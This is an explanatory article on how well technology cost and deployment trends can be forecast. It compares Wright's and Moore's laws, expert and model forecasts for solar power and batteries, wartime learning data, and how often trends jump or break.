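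*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the trend models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six.

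The experts' main failing seems to have been overconfidence. Meng and colleagues report that experts again gave narrower ranges than the models did for 2030. A trend model's range is calculated from past fluctuations, whereas experts have to judge how wrong they might be.

The comparison covers only six technologies in one sector and one decade, so a common cause such as cheap manufacturing could have lowered several costs at once. Its longest forecasts spanned only ten years. Rupert Way, who co-wrote the comparison, also belongs to the Oxford group that developed the trend models, so a test by outsiders would be welcome.

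The energy models behind much climate policy did even worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together.

| Path from 2010 to 2020 | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
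|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 77 |
| Fastest projections | just under 6% | about 54 |
| Long-run solar module trend | 10% | 35 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

Extending the module trend would have overestimated the 2020 cost by a factor of 1.8, compared with nearly four for the average projection.

The modelling teams call their results projections rather than forecasts because they describe what would follow from a set of assumptions, but policymakers still use them to plan. Many of the models use Wright's law, which would have produced much faster falls in cost, but their builders add limits. Some set a floor below which a cost can never go, and others cap the speed of deployment. The limits are there because a model that accounts for future cost declines would otherwise switch to solar power implausibly fast. But Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly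 fallen below the floors, and they knew of no empirical evidence for having floors at all.

Battery prices also fell faster than experts had forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. Actual prices reached that level in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper from October 2025, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

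Experts are sometimes too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasters expected nuclear costs to stop rising, just as they expected the fall in solar costs to slow, and in both cases they would have done better to expect the trend to continue. Way and colleagues consider the conventional energy projections more reliable for fossil fuels, whose prices have no clear long-run trend.

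Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how fast technologies with similar ratings improved. When they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The method could help most with new technologies, which have no cost history to extrapolate.

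### Deployment is harder to extrapolate than cost

Energy agencies have also underestimated how much solar power people would install. In the outlooks collected in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, they repeatedly predicted a slowdown within the next few years.

Simple extrapolation can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use grew by 2.6% a year. In 2013, solar supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy. Farmer and Lafond extended both trends and projected that solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. They gave this projection for comparison, without error estimates, and warned that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does.

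Solar power's share of the world's energy is well below what Farmer and Lafond extrapolated. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is about 3% of primary energy on their assumption that electricity accounts for 40% of it. Their extrapolation implies about 8% for that year. The IEA's optimistic scenario was wrong in the other direction. It had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050, and they were almost halfway there by 2024.

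Costs can in principle keep halving for a very long time, but a technology's share of the energy supply can't exceed 100%. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve to deployment, which requires an estimate of the ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that the standard fitting methods place the ceiling too low, and can do so even when the data cover 30% of the curve. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to a young technology will tend to predict that growth will end sooner than it does, which may partly explain why forecasts of solar power's growth have been too low.

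The remedy resembles what Farmer and Lafond did for costs when they pooled many technologies to learn how large the errors usually are. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025) reviews a decade of such work at Oxford, including a version of the error formula for Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues found that this version performs about as well as the one for Moore's law.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of how widely technologies are deployed. The researchers fitted an asymmetric S-curve to 120 growth histories, from canals to mobile phones, and compared its forecasts with later data. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when the technology had reached only 5% of its final level and the forecast extended decades ahead.

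The true error for a young technology is probably larger than these tests suggest, because all 120 technologies are mature and Wagenvoort kept only series that covered a complete S-curve. A forecaster looking at a technology at 5% of its potential doesn't know whether it will complete the curve or fail first.

The method also gives wide ranges for technologies that are still growing. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast with 90% probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, a 16-fold range. Their median, about 85, is close to all the useful energy the world consumes today and far above most official scenarios. Their range for wind is 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year, and according to Wagenvoort's thesis, that forecast is below many of the scenarios climate planners use.

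## Does cumulative production predict costs better than the calendar?

Cumulative production predicts costs slightly better than the calendar, at least when the forecaster already knows future production. Without that knowledge, Wright's law, which uses cumulative production, and Moore's law, which uses time, perform about equally well, because production of most technologies in the data grew exponentially. The choice between them becomes important if production stops growing. Few peacetime series include such a change, so some of the best evidence comes from American factories in the Second World War.

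### Six candidate laws

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for how a technology's cost changes. In the table, y is the unit cost, t is the year, q is production in that year and x is cumulative production. The constants a, b and c differ between technologies and formulas.

| Law | Formula | What progress depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = at + b | Time |
| Wright | log y = a log x + b | All production so far |
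| Lagged Wright | log y = a log(x − q) + b | Production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | log y = a log q + b | The scale of current production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | log y = a log q + c log(x − q) + b | Current scale and past production |
| Nordhaus | log y = at + c log x + b | Time and all production so far |

They tested the formulas on 62 technologies, using earlier data to forecast later costs that were already known. They measured each error as the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast cost. They then took the square root of that error, because the square root grows roughly linearly with the forecast horizon.

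The root error started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the law, and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 for each additional year of forecast horizon. This is the 2.5% a year mentioned earlier, which doesn't compound. A root error that starts at 0.175 and grows by 0.025 a year reaches 0.425 after ten years. Squaring that gives 0.18, which means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5. After twenty years the factor is about 2.9.

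Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster with the forecast horizon, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was significantly worse over short horizons, so past production seems to matter as well as current scale. A stricter test of Goddard's law would need technologies whose annual production fell a lot, and the database has hardly any. The SKC law did worse over long horizons. Nagy and colleagues think its extra constant made it fit the noise in short series.

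They dropped the Nordhaus law from the ranking because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data. The law has one term for time and one for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows steadily, both terms follow almost the same straight line, so many splits between them fit the past equally well. Suppose log cost falls by 0.10 a year. One split attributes the whole fall to time, while another attributes a fall of 0.30 to production and a rise of 0.20 to time. Both give the same forecast while production keeps growing at the old rate, but very different forecasts when that rate changes.

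Forecast errors depend much more on the technology than on the law used to predict its cost. Combining the lowest starting error with the slowest error growth, and the highest with the fastest, gives ten-year errors ranging from a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 across the laws and from 1.05 to 3.6 across the technologies. These are outer limits, since a technology with a large starting error needn't also have fast-growing errors. The technologies differ more because some costs fluctuate far more than others, and no formula removes those fluctuations, whereas the laws mostly extend the same smooth trend in slightly different ways.

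Tests like this also favor Wright's law because they use actual future production. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so a real forecast for 2035 would require forecasting production first. Even with the true production figures, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law in Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts of 51 technologies, and the two usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate if a forecaster expects production to keep growing as before.

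Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, was more favourable to Wright's law, finding that it estimated future costs with little bias on a logarithmic scale. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found in the 2008 version of this work that Wright's law was vastly superior to a time trend. He forecast costs one to six doublings of cumulative production ahead, while Lafond and colleagues forecast them a set number of years ahead, and the data sets also differed. We give more weight to the two larger comparisons, which agree with each other, although they draw on much the same database.

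Alberth also found that forecasts exaggerate cost reductions when converted back into money. If the forecast is $1 and the actual cost is equally likely to be double that ($2) or half ($0.50), the actual cost averages $1.25. Forecasts from Moore's law have the same problem.

### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Sahal explained in 1979 why the laws give such similar results. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

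y = B·exp(−mt)

x = A·exp(gt)

The second equation gives t = log(x/A)/g. Putting this into the first gives:

y = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of w = m/g. A technology can therefore obey Wright's law perfectly even if its cost depends only on time. Lafond and colleagues estimated the exponent separately from the two growth rates, so we can use their estimates to check whether w = m/g.

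| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly growth in log cumulative production | Ratio | Measured Wright exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 0.039 | 0.023 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

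The match is close except for wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew very unevenly.

The exponent for isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, shows why these numbers may not measure learning. Taken literally, it means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 69%. But the series covers only nine years, in which cumulative production grew by about a fifth. The exponent is high because the cost fell while cumulative production grew little, and something other than production could just as well have lowered the cost.

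Recessions and booms do little to help separate the laws. They change output but not the calendar, but cumulative production smooths out most of these fluctuations. If a factory that has made 1,000 units makes 50 this year instead of the usual 100, its output has halved, but its cumulative production is only 4.5% lower than it would have been.

Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing. If production follows a random walk with growth rate g and volatility σ, then:

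variance of the yearly growth in cumulative production ≈ σ²·tanh(g/2)

When the growth rate g is small, tanh(g/2) is close to g/2. If production grows at a rate of 0.10 with a volatility of 0.10, the volatility of cumulative production is only about 0.022. The logarithm of cumulative production then rises almost linearly with time.

### What happens if production stops growing

Suppose that annual production of solar modules stays at its current level for ten years. Cumulative production has been growing at a rate of 0.318, so annual production is about 0.318 times the total so far. Ten more years at that level add 3.18 times the total, which brings cumulative production to 4.18 times its starting level. Wright's law then predicts that the cost will be 4.18^(−0.38), or 0.58, times what it was. Moore's law predicts exp(−0.121 × 10), or 0.30, regardless of production.

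| Years since production stopped growing | Total fall in cost, Moore's law | Total fall in cost, Wright's law | Current yearly fall, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 45% | 30% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 42% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 91% | 53% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 1.1% |

Under Wright's law, costs are falling less than half as fast within five years, because cumulative production takes longer to double. Each doubling used to take 2.2 years, but the next three take about 3, 6 and 13 years.

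Even a stall this long might not show which law is right. After ten years the two predictions differ by 0.67 in log cost. With a volatility of 0.153 and about 40 years of past data, the random-walk error formula gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for a ten-year forecast, so the difference is only 1.2 standard deviations. Researchers would need to see production stall in many technologies.

Solar power can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if it did, solar and wind would become the only sources of useful energy around 2036. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for how deployment will slow. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, and in November 2026 they still called the best method an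 open question.

### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

A government that subsidises a new technology to make it cheaper assumes that production lowers costs. But lower costs also raise production, because people buy more when prices fall. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from What's New Under the Sun, gives an example in which the cost of solar panels falls 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each price cut doubles demand. Cumulative production then doubles every two years, and the cost falls 20% with each doubling. The data fit Wright's law perfectly, but a subsidy would not lower the cost.

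Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out how far this can distort estimates of learning. In his model, cost falls at rate h because of exogenous progress, which covers everything except learning, such as research and inventions from other industries. Learning lowers it further, with a true Wright exponent of b. A 1% fall in price raises demand by ε%, and demand also grows at rate z for unrelated reasons. A researcher who compares cost with cumulative production will then find:

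measured exponent = (h + bz)/(εh + z)

Nordhaus considers an industry where exogenous progress cuts costs by 1% a year (h = 0.01), demand would grow by 4% a year at constant prices (z = 0.04), and the price elasticity of demand is 1 (ε = 1). If there is no learning, the measured learning exponent is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so each doubling of cumulative production seems to cut the cost by 13%. If the true exponent, b, is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4. The measured exponent is too high whenever there is some exogenous progress and ε times b is less than 1.

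Time and cumulative production move together too closely for a formula that includes both to separate their effects reliably. Nordhaus tried such a formula on the productivity of American business from 1948 to 2007. The exponent on cumulative production was 0.28 when he used production alone and 2.15 when he added time. Since cumulative output was growing by roughly 4% a year, the higher exponent implies that productivity would have fallen by about 7% a year without learning, which is absurd. He then estimated exponents for 34 industries with and without a time trend, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.009. The problem is especially severe for whole industries, because their output tends to grow smoothly, but the same problem made the Nordhaus law forecast so badly.

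There is also evidence of progress with hardly any production. Lafond and colleagues report that Funk and Magee found significant improvements in technologies that had not yet reached the market. Magee's group later used patents instead of production to measure experience, and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where the number of new patents per year did not. These findings are evidence against production being the only source of progress, but weaker evidence against the view that production becomes important later, once there is a factory to improve.

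Some of the best evidence that factories learn comes from a car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson followed for a year after a major redesign. The plant's equipment changed little, but its defect rate fell in a straight line against cumulative production, with both on logarithmic scales. What's New Under the Sun describes, for example, how the plant adjusted the chemistry of the plastic in one part because it didn't always fit with another. When a second shift started midway through the year, its defect rate on its first full day matched the first shift's. The knowledge was evidently in the plant's procedures and not only in the heads of experienced workers. However, we can't infer much from one year at one plant about how much of a thirty-year fall in cost comes from learning.

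### The Second World War as a natural experiment

To separate learning from other progress, researchers need production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production, where the needs of the battlefield determined how much the government ordered. Production rose quickly, levelled off and then fell, so it did not simply follow the calendar. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously.

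The researchers assembled three data sets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series on ships, aircraft and vehicles, some from Ford's archives. The second has the unit costs of 523 military products at two dates, early and late in the war, from a formerly classified handbook. The third has monthly price indices for military contracts. For each, they estimated how much of the monthly change in log cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much with a constant trend over time.

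| Data set | Monthly fall in log cost | Wright exponent, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.066 | 0.22 | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.008 | 0.06 | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.008 | 0.11 | 46% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. If the same were true of solar modules, ten years of constant production would lower their cost by about 58%, between the 42% predicted by Wright's law and the 70% predicted by Moore's law. This is only an illustration, since aircraft in the 1940s may be a poor guide to solar modules.

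Experience's estimated share of the improvement is largest in the data on labour hours, but those data may overstate it. Factories also installed more machinery during the war, which reduces labour hours without necessarily reducing total cost by as much. An earlier study by Thompson found that most of the improvement in building Liberty cargo ships came from extra capital. Mishina, who studied the Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers, found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the growth. Lafond and colleagues reply that Mishina's finding does not hold across their much larger sample.

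The contract prices are the weakest evidence of the three. The estimated effect of experience on them is not statistically significant once time is in the formula, and it disappears when each branch of the military has its own time trend. The results also depend on how much experience firms had before the war, which the researchers had to estimate. For aircraft, they assumed that earlier production equalled a fifth of wartime production. Under other assumptions, time often had a larger share, but not more than about 70% unless the assumptions were implausible.

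In the data on labour hours, the time trend alone lowers labour per unit by 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. Very few technologies improve that fast in peacetime. The trend probably includes new machinery and other effects of the war effort, so it isn't the steady, automatic progress assumed in Moore's law.

The wartime study supports an effect of experience on prices, but it attributes about half of the decline to something else. It therefore only partly supports Our World in Data's reading, which is that experience drove prices down and not the reverse. The study also found large differences between products, so the average is a poor guide to what a subsidy would do for any particular one.

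### Do learning rates decline?

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative production. If the learning rate declines as production grows, costs will level off sooner than the law predicts. A slowdown in the yearly fall in cost isn't enough to show that the learning rate is declining, because the solar example has such a slowdown even with a constant learning rate.

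Evan Boone found that a formula with a declining learning rate fitted the costs of goods bought by the US Air Force better than Wright's law did. Brandon Johnson later found much the same. However, these formulas have little theory behind them, and a more flexible formula can fit past costs better without improving forecasts, as happened with the Nordhaus law.

A technology's learning rate may decline because its parts improve at different rates. Ferioli (2009) treats energy technologies as sums of components and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how single components improve. Suppose that a product costs $100, half of it for a component with a 20% learning rate and half for installation that never gets cheaper. The first doubling of cumulative production lowers the total to $90, a fall of 10%. After ten doublings the total is about $55, almost all of it installation,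 and the next doubling lowers it by only 2%. The product's learning rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, even though the learning rates of its two parts have stayed the same.

Wind power fits this pattern because turbines have become cheaper while installation costs have stayed flat. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines are harder to install, and that this offsets what installers learn. Solar power doesn't fit the pattern, because its other investment costs have fallen about as fast as the cost of modules. Solar panels have stayed roughly the same size, and installing them has become simpler and more standardised. A decline in the learning rate therefore isn't inevitable, but forecasters should check whether a large part of the cost has stopped falling.

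Improvement may also become harder within a single component. What's New Under the Sun describes a model by Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell in which a production process has 100 steps and the firm makes random changes, keeping those that help. As the process gets better, fewer changes help. The model doesn't produce Wright's law if the steps are independent, but if changing one step also affects four others, costs follow something close to it for much of the technology's life. In this model, an experience curve can stay straight for a long time before progress runs out.

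Learning rates can also change for reasons outside the technology. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, links changes in the learning rates of energy technologies to government deployment programmes.

The measured learning rate can also fall while producers learn as much from each doubling of cumulative production as before. Suppose half of the fall in solar costs comes from time and half from experience. At the past growth rate of cumulative production, 0.318, the measured learning rate is 23%. If cumulative production grew twice as fast, each doubling would take half as long and include half as much of the progress that comes with time, so the measured rate would drop to 18%. If growth slowed instead, the measured rate would rise, which could hide a real decline in learning from experience.

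## How often do trends jump or change rate?

Jumps worth a century of progress are rare, but changes in a trend's rate are fairly common, and some well-measured technologies have had one every decade or two. Published counts vary a lot because researchers define breaks differently and many chose to study technologies in which they already suspected a break.

### Jumps worth a century

The broadest survey of jumps is by AI Impacts, which examined 38 trends (37 according to one summary) in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They called a jump large if the answer was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it, which they judged by eye.

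*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years of progress |
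|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
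| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Travel speed across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

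Some of these jumps happened when a technology that had been improving gradually first became able to compete for the record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liners.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. If we expect linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876. If we expect a hyperbola, which curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, none of those jumps reached ten years of expected progress, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13.

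Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate of such jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, but this average weights short and long trends equally. For example, if one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has a jump in 9,900, their rates are 1% and 0.01%, which average about 0.5%. Pooling their years gives two jumps in 10,000 years, or 0.02%. AI Impacts also got about 0.02% when it pooled the years of all its trends, but that figure is flawed too, because the pool includes thousands of early years with poor data.

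Jumps were much more common in some kinds of metric than in others. Of the 88 jumps worth ten years or more, 73 were in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance had two, neither large. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest, had none.

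### Why the survey gives an upper bound

The survey's cases came from people who suspected a jump. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions through social media, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Such a sample can contain a far higher share of trends with jumps than technology as a whole. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trends contain a jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate. If people suggest half of those 20 but only 2% of the smooth trends, the sample will have 10 trends with jumps and about 20 without. A third of the sample will then contain a jump, much as in the survey, although the true share is 2%.

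The bound isn't strict, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. It also applies only to sudden progress. People who suggest dramatic breakthroughs have little reason to suggest technologies that slowed down, so the survey is weak evidence of how often progress slows.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps, or 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%.

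To get a yearly rate, he measured how long the big jumps took to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Excluding printing, which jumped in 1450, the waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88. So he put the chance of a big jump at about 1% a year for a technology that has one at some point. Multiplying by the 10% of technologies that do gives 0.1% a year for technologies in general.

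This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement is weak evidence. Sempere's figure depends on his guess of one third, and AI Impacts' figure covers trends that began thousands of years earlier. Sempere also relied on quick personal judgements and warned that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many.

Another objection, from a researcher at the AI Impacts project, was that Wikipedia's entries differ in breadth. An entry like robotics covers many technologies, so at least one of them is likely to have jumped, whereas an entry like condoms covers few. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, although medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad entries.

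### A jump often starts a faster trend

Fifteen of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts survey had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If this pattern is real, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress.

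However, sparse data may explain part of the link. Suppose a metric has been gaining 2 units a year and then starts gaining 20, without a jump. If the next data point comes ten years later, it will be 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. The survey's method would record this as a 90-year jump. With yearly data, the first year of the new trend would register as a jump of only nine years, which is too small to count.

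A rate can also change without a jump of that size. The average gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the average pace up to then.

### Testing chip prices for breaks

With enough data, researchers can use a statistical test to distinguish a change of rate from noise. Semiconductors are one of the best-documented cases. In 2006, economists tested three series of American chip prices, which drew on the Federal Reserve's monthly price data from 1992 onwards. The prices are adjusted for quality, so a better chip at the same price counts as a price cut.

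The econometricians Bai and Perron developed the test to find breaks whose dates are not known in advance. It starts with the changes in log price from one period to the next. For every possible date, it compares the average change before that date with the average after it, then picks the date with the strongest contrast. Searching many dates will turn up some contrast even in random data, so the test requires a bigger difference than a test of one date chosen in advance would. If the first break passes, the procedure splits the series there and searches both parts for another. The economists allowed for at most two breaks.

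| Series | Yearly price fall before the mid-1990s | Yearly price fall, 1994–2001 | First break | Second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30% (from 1988) | 63% | 1994 | 2001 |
| DRAM memory chips | 28% (from 1975) | 48% | 1995 | 2001, weaker evidence |
| All integrated circuits | 22.5% (from 1975) | about 45% | 1995, weaker evidence | None found |

At the first break, the fall in microprocessor prices accelerated sharply, from halving about every 23 months to halving about every 8. The second break was a slowdown, but from 2001 to 2004 the price of all integrated circuits still fell by about 28% a year, faster than before 1994. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability.

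The evidence is strongest for microprocessors because their prices fell fairly smoothly. DRAM prices swing with gluts and shortages, which makes a change in the underlying trend harder to detect. The economists had noticed the breaks on a graph before they tested them. The test shows that the breaks were probably real, but chips may not be typical of other technologies.

A price trend can change without a matching change in the technology. The economists used the accounts of Intel and the memory maker Micron to separate changes in profit margins from changes in cost, and found that margins accounted for a notable part of both breaks. They also found that the time between new generations of manufacturing technology got shorter at some point between 1993 and 1998, so faster technical progress probably contributed to the first break. But that interval stayed short until at least 2004, even though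 the price trend had broken in 2001 and costs were also falling more slowly.

### Kinks in experience curves

Energy researchers also look for breaks in experience curves. They call a change in the learning rate a kink because it bends the straight line that Wright's law predicts on logarithmic scales.

In *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, Wei, Smith and Sohn looked for kinks in the cost trends of eight energy technologies. In five of them, costs started to fall by a larger percentage per doubling of production: compact fluorescent lamps, general fluorescent lighting, two kinds of ballast (the device that regulates the current in a fluorescent lamp) and installed solar panels. They believe that government standards and incentives at least partly explain each kink.

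Five of the eight technologies had a kink, but that share is not a base rate for energy technologies, because all eight had a known history of government support. The 2017 journal version covers six technologies, including the five with a kink, so a small change in the selection can change the share a lot.

Faster production growth alone could lower the measured learning rate, as in the earlier solar example. In these five cases the measured learning rate rose, so a change in production growth could explain the kinks only if growth had slowed.

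Early costs can also depart from a straight experience curve. According to a paper in the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), the early costs of environmental equipment for power plants departed substantially from the straight line of Wright's law. A forecaster who fitted a line to the first few years of such a technology could mistake the end of an unusual early period for a break in the trend.

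### How steps add up to a smooth trend

M'Hamdi and Jeong's data on electronic components suggest that sudden advances are normal at a fine enough scale. Of the 63 episodes of substantial advance across the 29 capabilities in the data, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the threshold for a substantial advance from a 12% improvement to a doubling. In 73 three-year windows that each began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average.

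Both figures partly reflect how rare advances are. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, a substantial advance occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about one in nine. If advances came at random at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last only one year, which is more than M'Hamdi and Jeong observed. The windows are also defined to start with a big gain, so the first year was bound to supply a large share of the gain. The data show that these components usually improve in steps, but not that the steps are more isolated than they would be by chance.

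The steps are also hard to forecast. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict them from each capability's past record, and found that adding twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, made the forecasts worse.

Steps can add up to a smooth trend over time. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tracked the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chips from Intel and its forerunner Fairchild between 1959 and 2013. When they fitted two exponentials, the doubling time lengthened from 17 months to 33 months in the early 1970s. Six successive waves fit the data better, even after a penalty for the more complicated model. In a typical wave, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

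A tenfold rise every nine years is the same as a doubling every 33 months, so the waves average out to almost exactly the later exponential. Over the whole 54 years there is one change of rate, but the year-by-year data show six flat spells. The number of flat spells is less certain, because Burg and Ausubel's procedure for finding the waves favored flat periods.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built this pattern into a forecasting model. They described 25 technologies, from light bulbs to car batteries, as a series of steps separated by waits with no improvement. The long-run growth rate is the average step divided by the average wait. For example, the resolution of LCD monitors rose by about 65% every 3.3 years, or 16% a year.

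They tested the model on the most recent five years of each series. Its median error was 0.20, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve and 0.24 for a forecast of no progress. Over a few years, then, assuming no progress may give a better forecast than extending the trend. The test provides little evidence about longer forecasts, in which more steps have time to occur.

A product can also improve at a steady exponential rate even if none of its components do, because averaging over many components smooths out their jumps. Suppose a product's performance depends equally on 20 components, each of which independently has a one-in-nine chance of doubling its performance in any year. Over ten years, the log performance of a single component rises by 0.77 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, which is almost as large as the rise itself. The average across all 20 components has the same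 expected rise, but a standard deviation of only 0.15.

Researchers disagree about whether progress is smooth partly because they look at different timescales. Singh and colleagues, who study whole domains over long periods, point to a temporary flattening of progress in the optical equipment that prints chip patterns. A flat spell of several years could matter a great deal to a company selling that equipment, but it is only a small deviation in a fifty-year trend.

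### From break counts to a hazard

No published study appears to estimate the distribution of how long technology trends last. The closest substitute is the AI Impacts list of trends that stopped. Its eleven series contain 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress lasting 5 to 78 years. The periods of progress total about 460 years, so the 18 plateaus imply a stopping hazard of 3.9% a year.

If the hazard is constant, a trend has a 96.1% chance of surviving each year, and so a 67% chance (0.961^10) of lasting another decade. The average lifetime is 460/18, or about 26 years. This is longer than the observed average of 20 years because five of the periods are censored.

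The result depends on what counts as a stop. AI Impacts counted pauses as short as five years, including two slowdowns in the energy of particle accelerators that were not complete stops. Only eight of the 18 plateaus are known to have lasted 20 years or more. If we treat the other ten as part of continuing trends and count their 104 years as years of progress, the hazard falls to eight stops in 564 years, or 1.4% a year.

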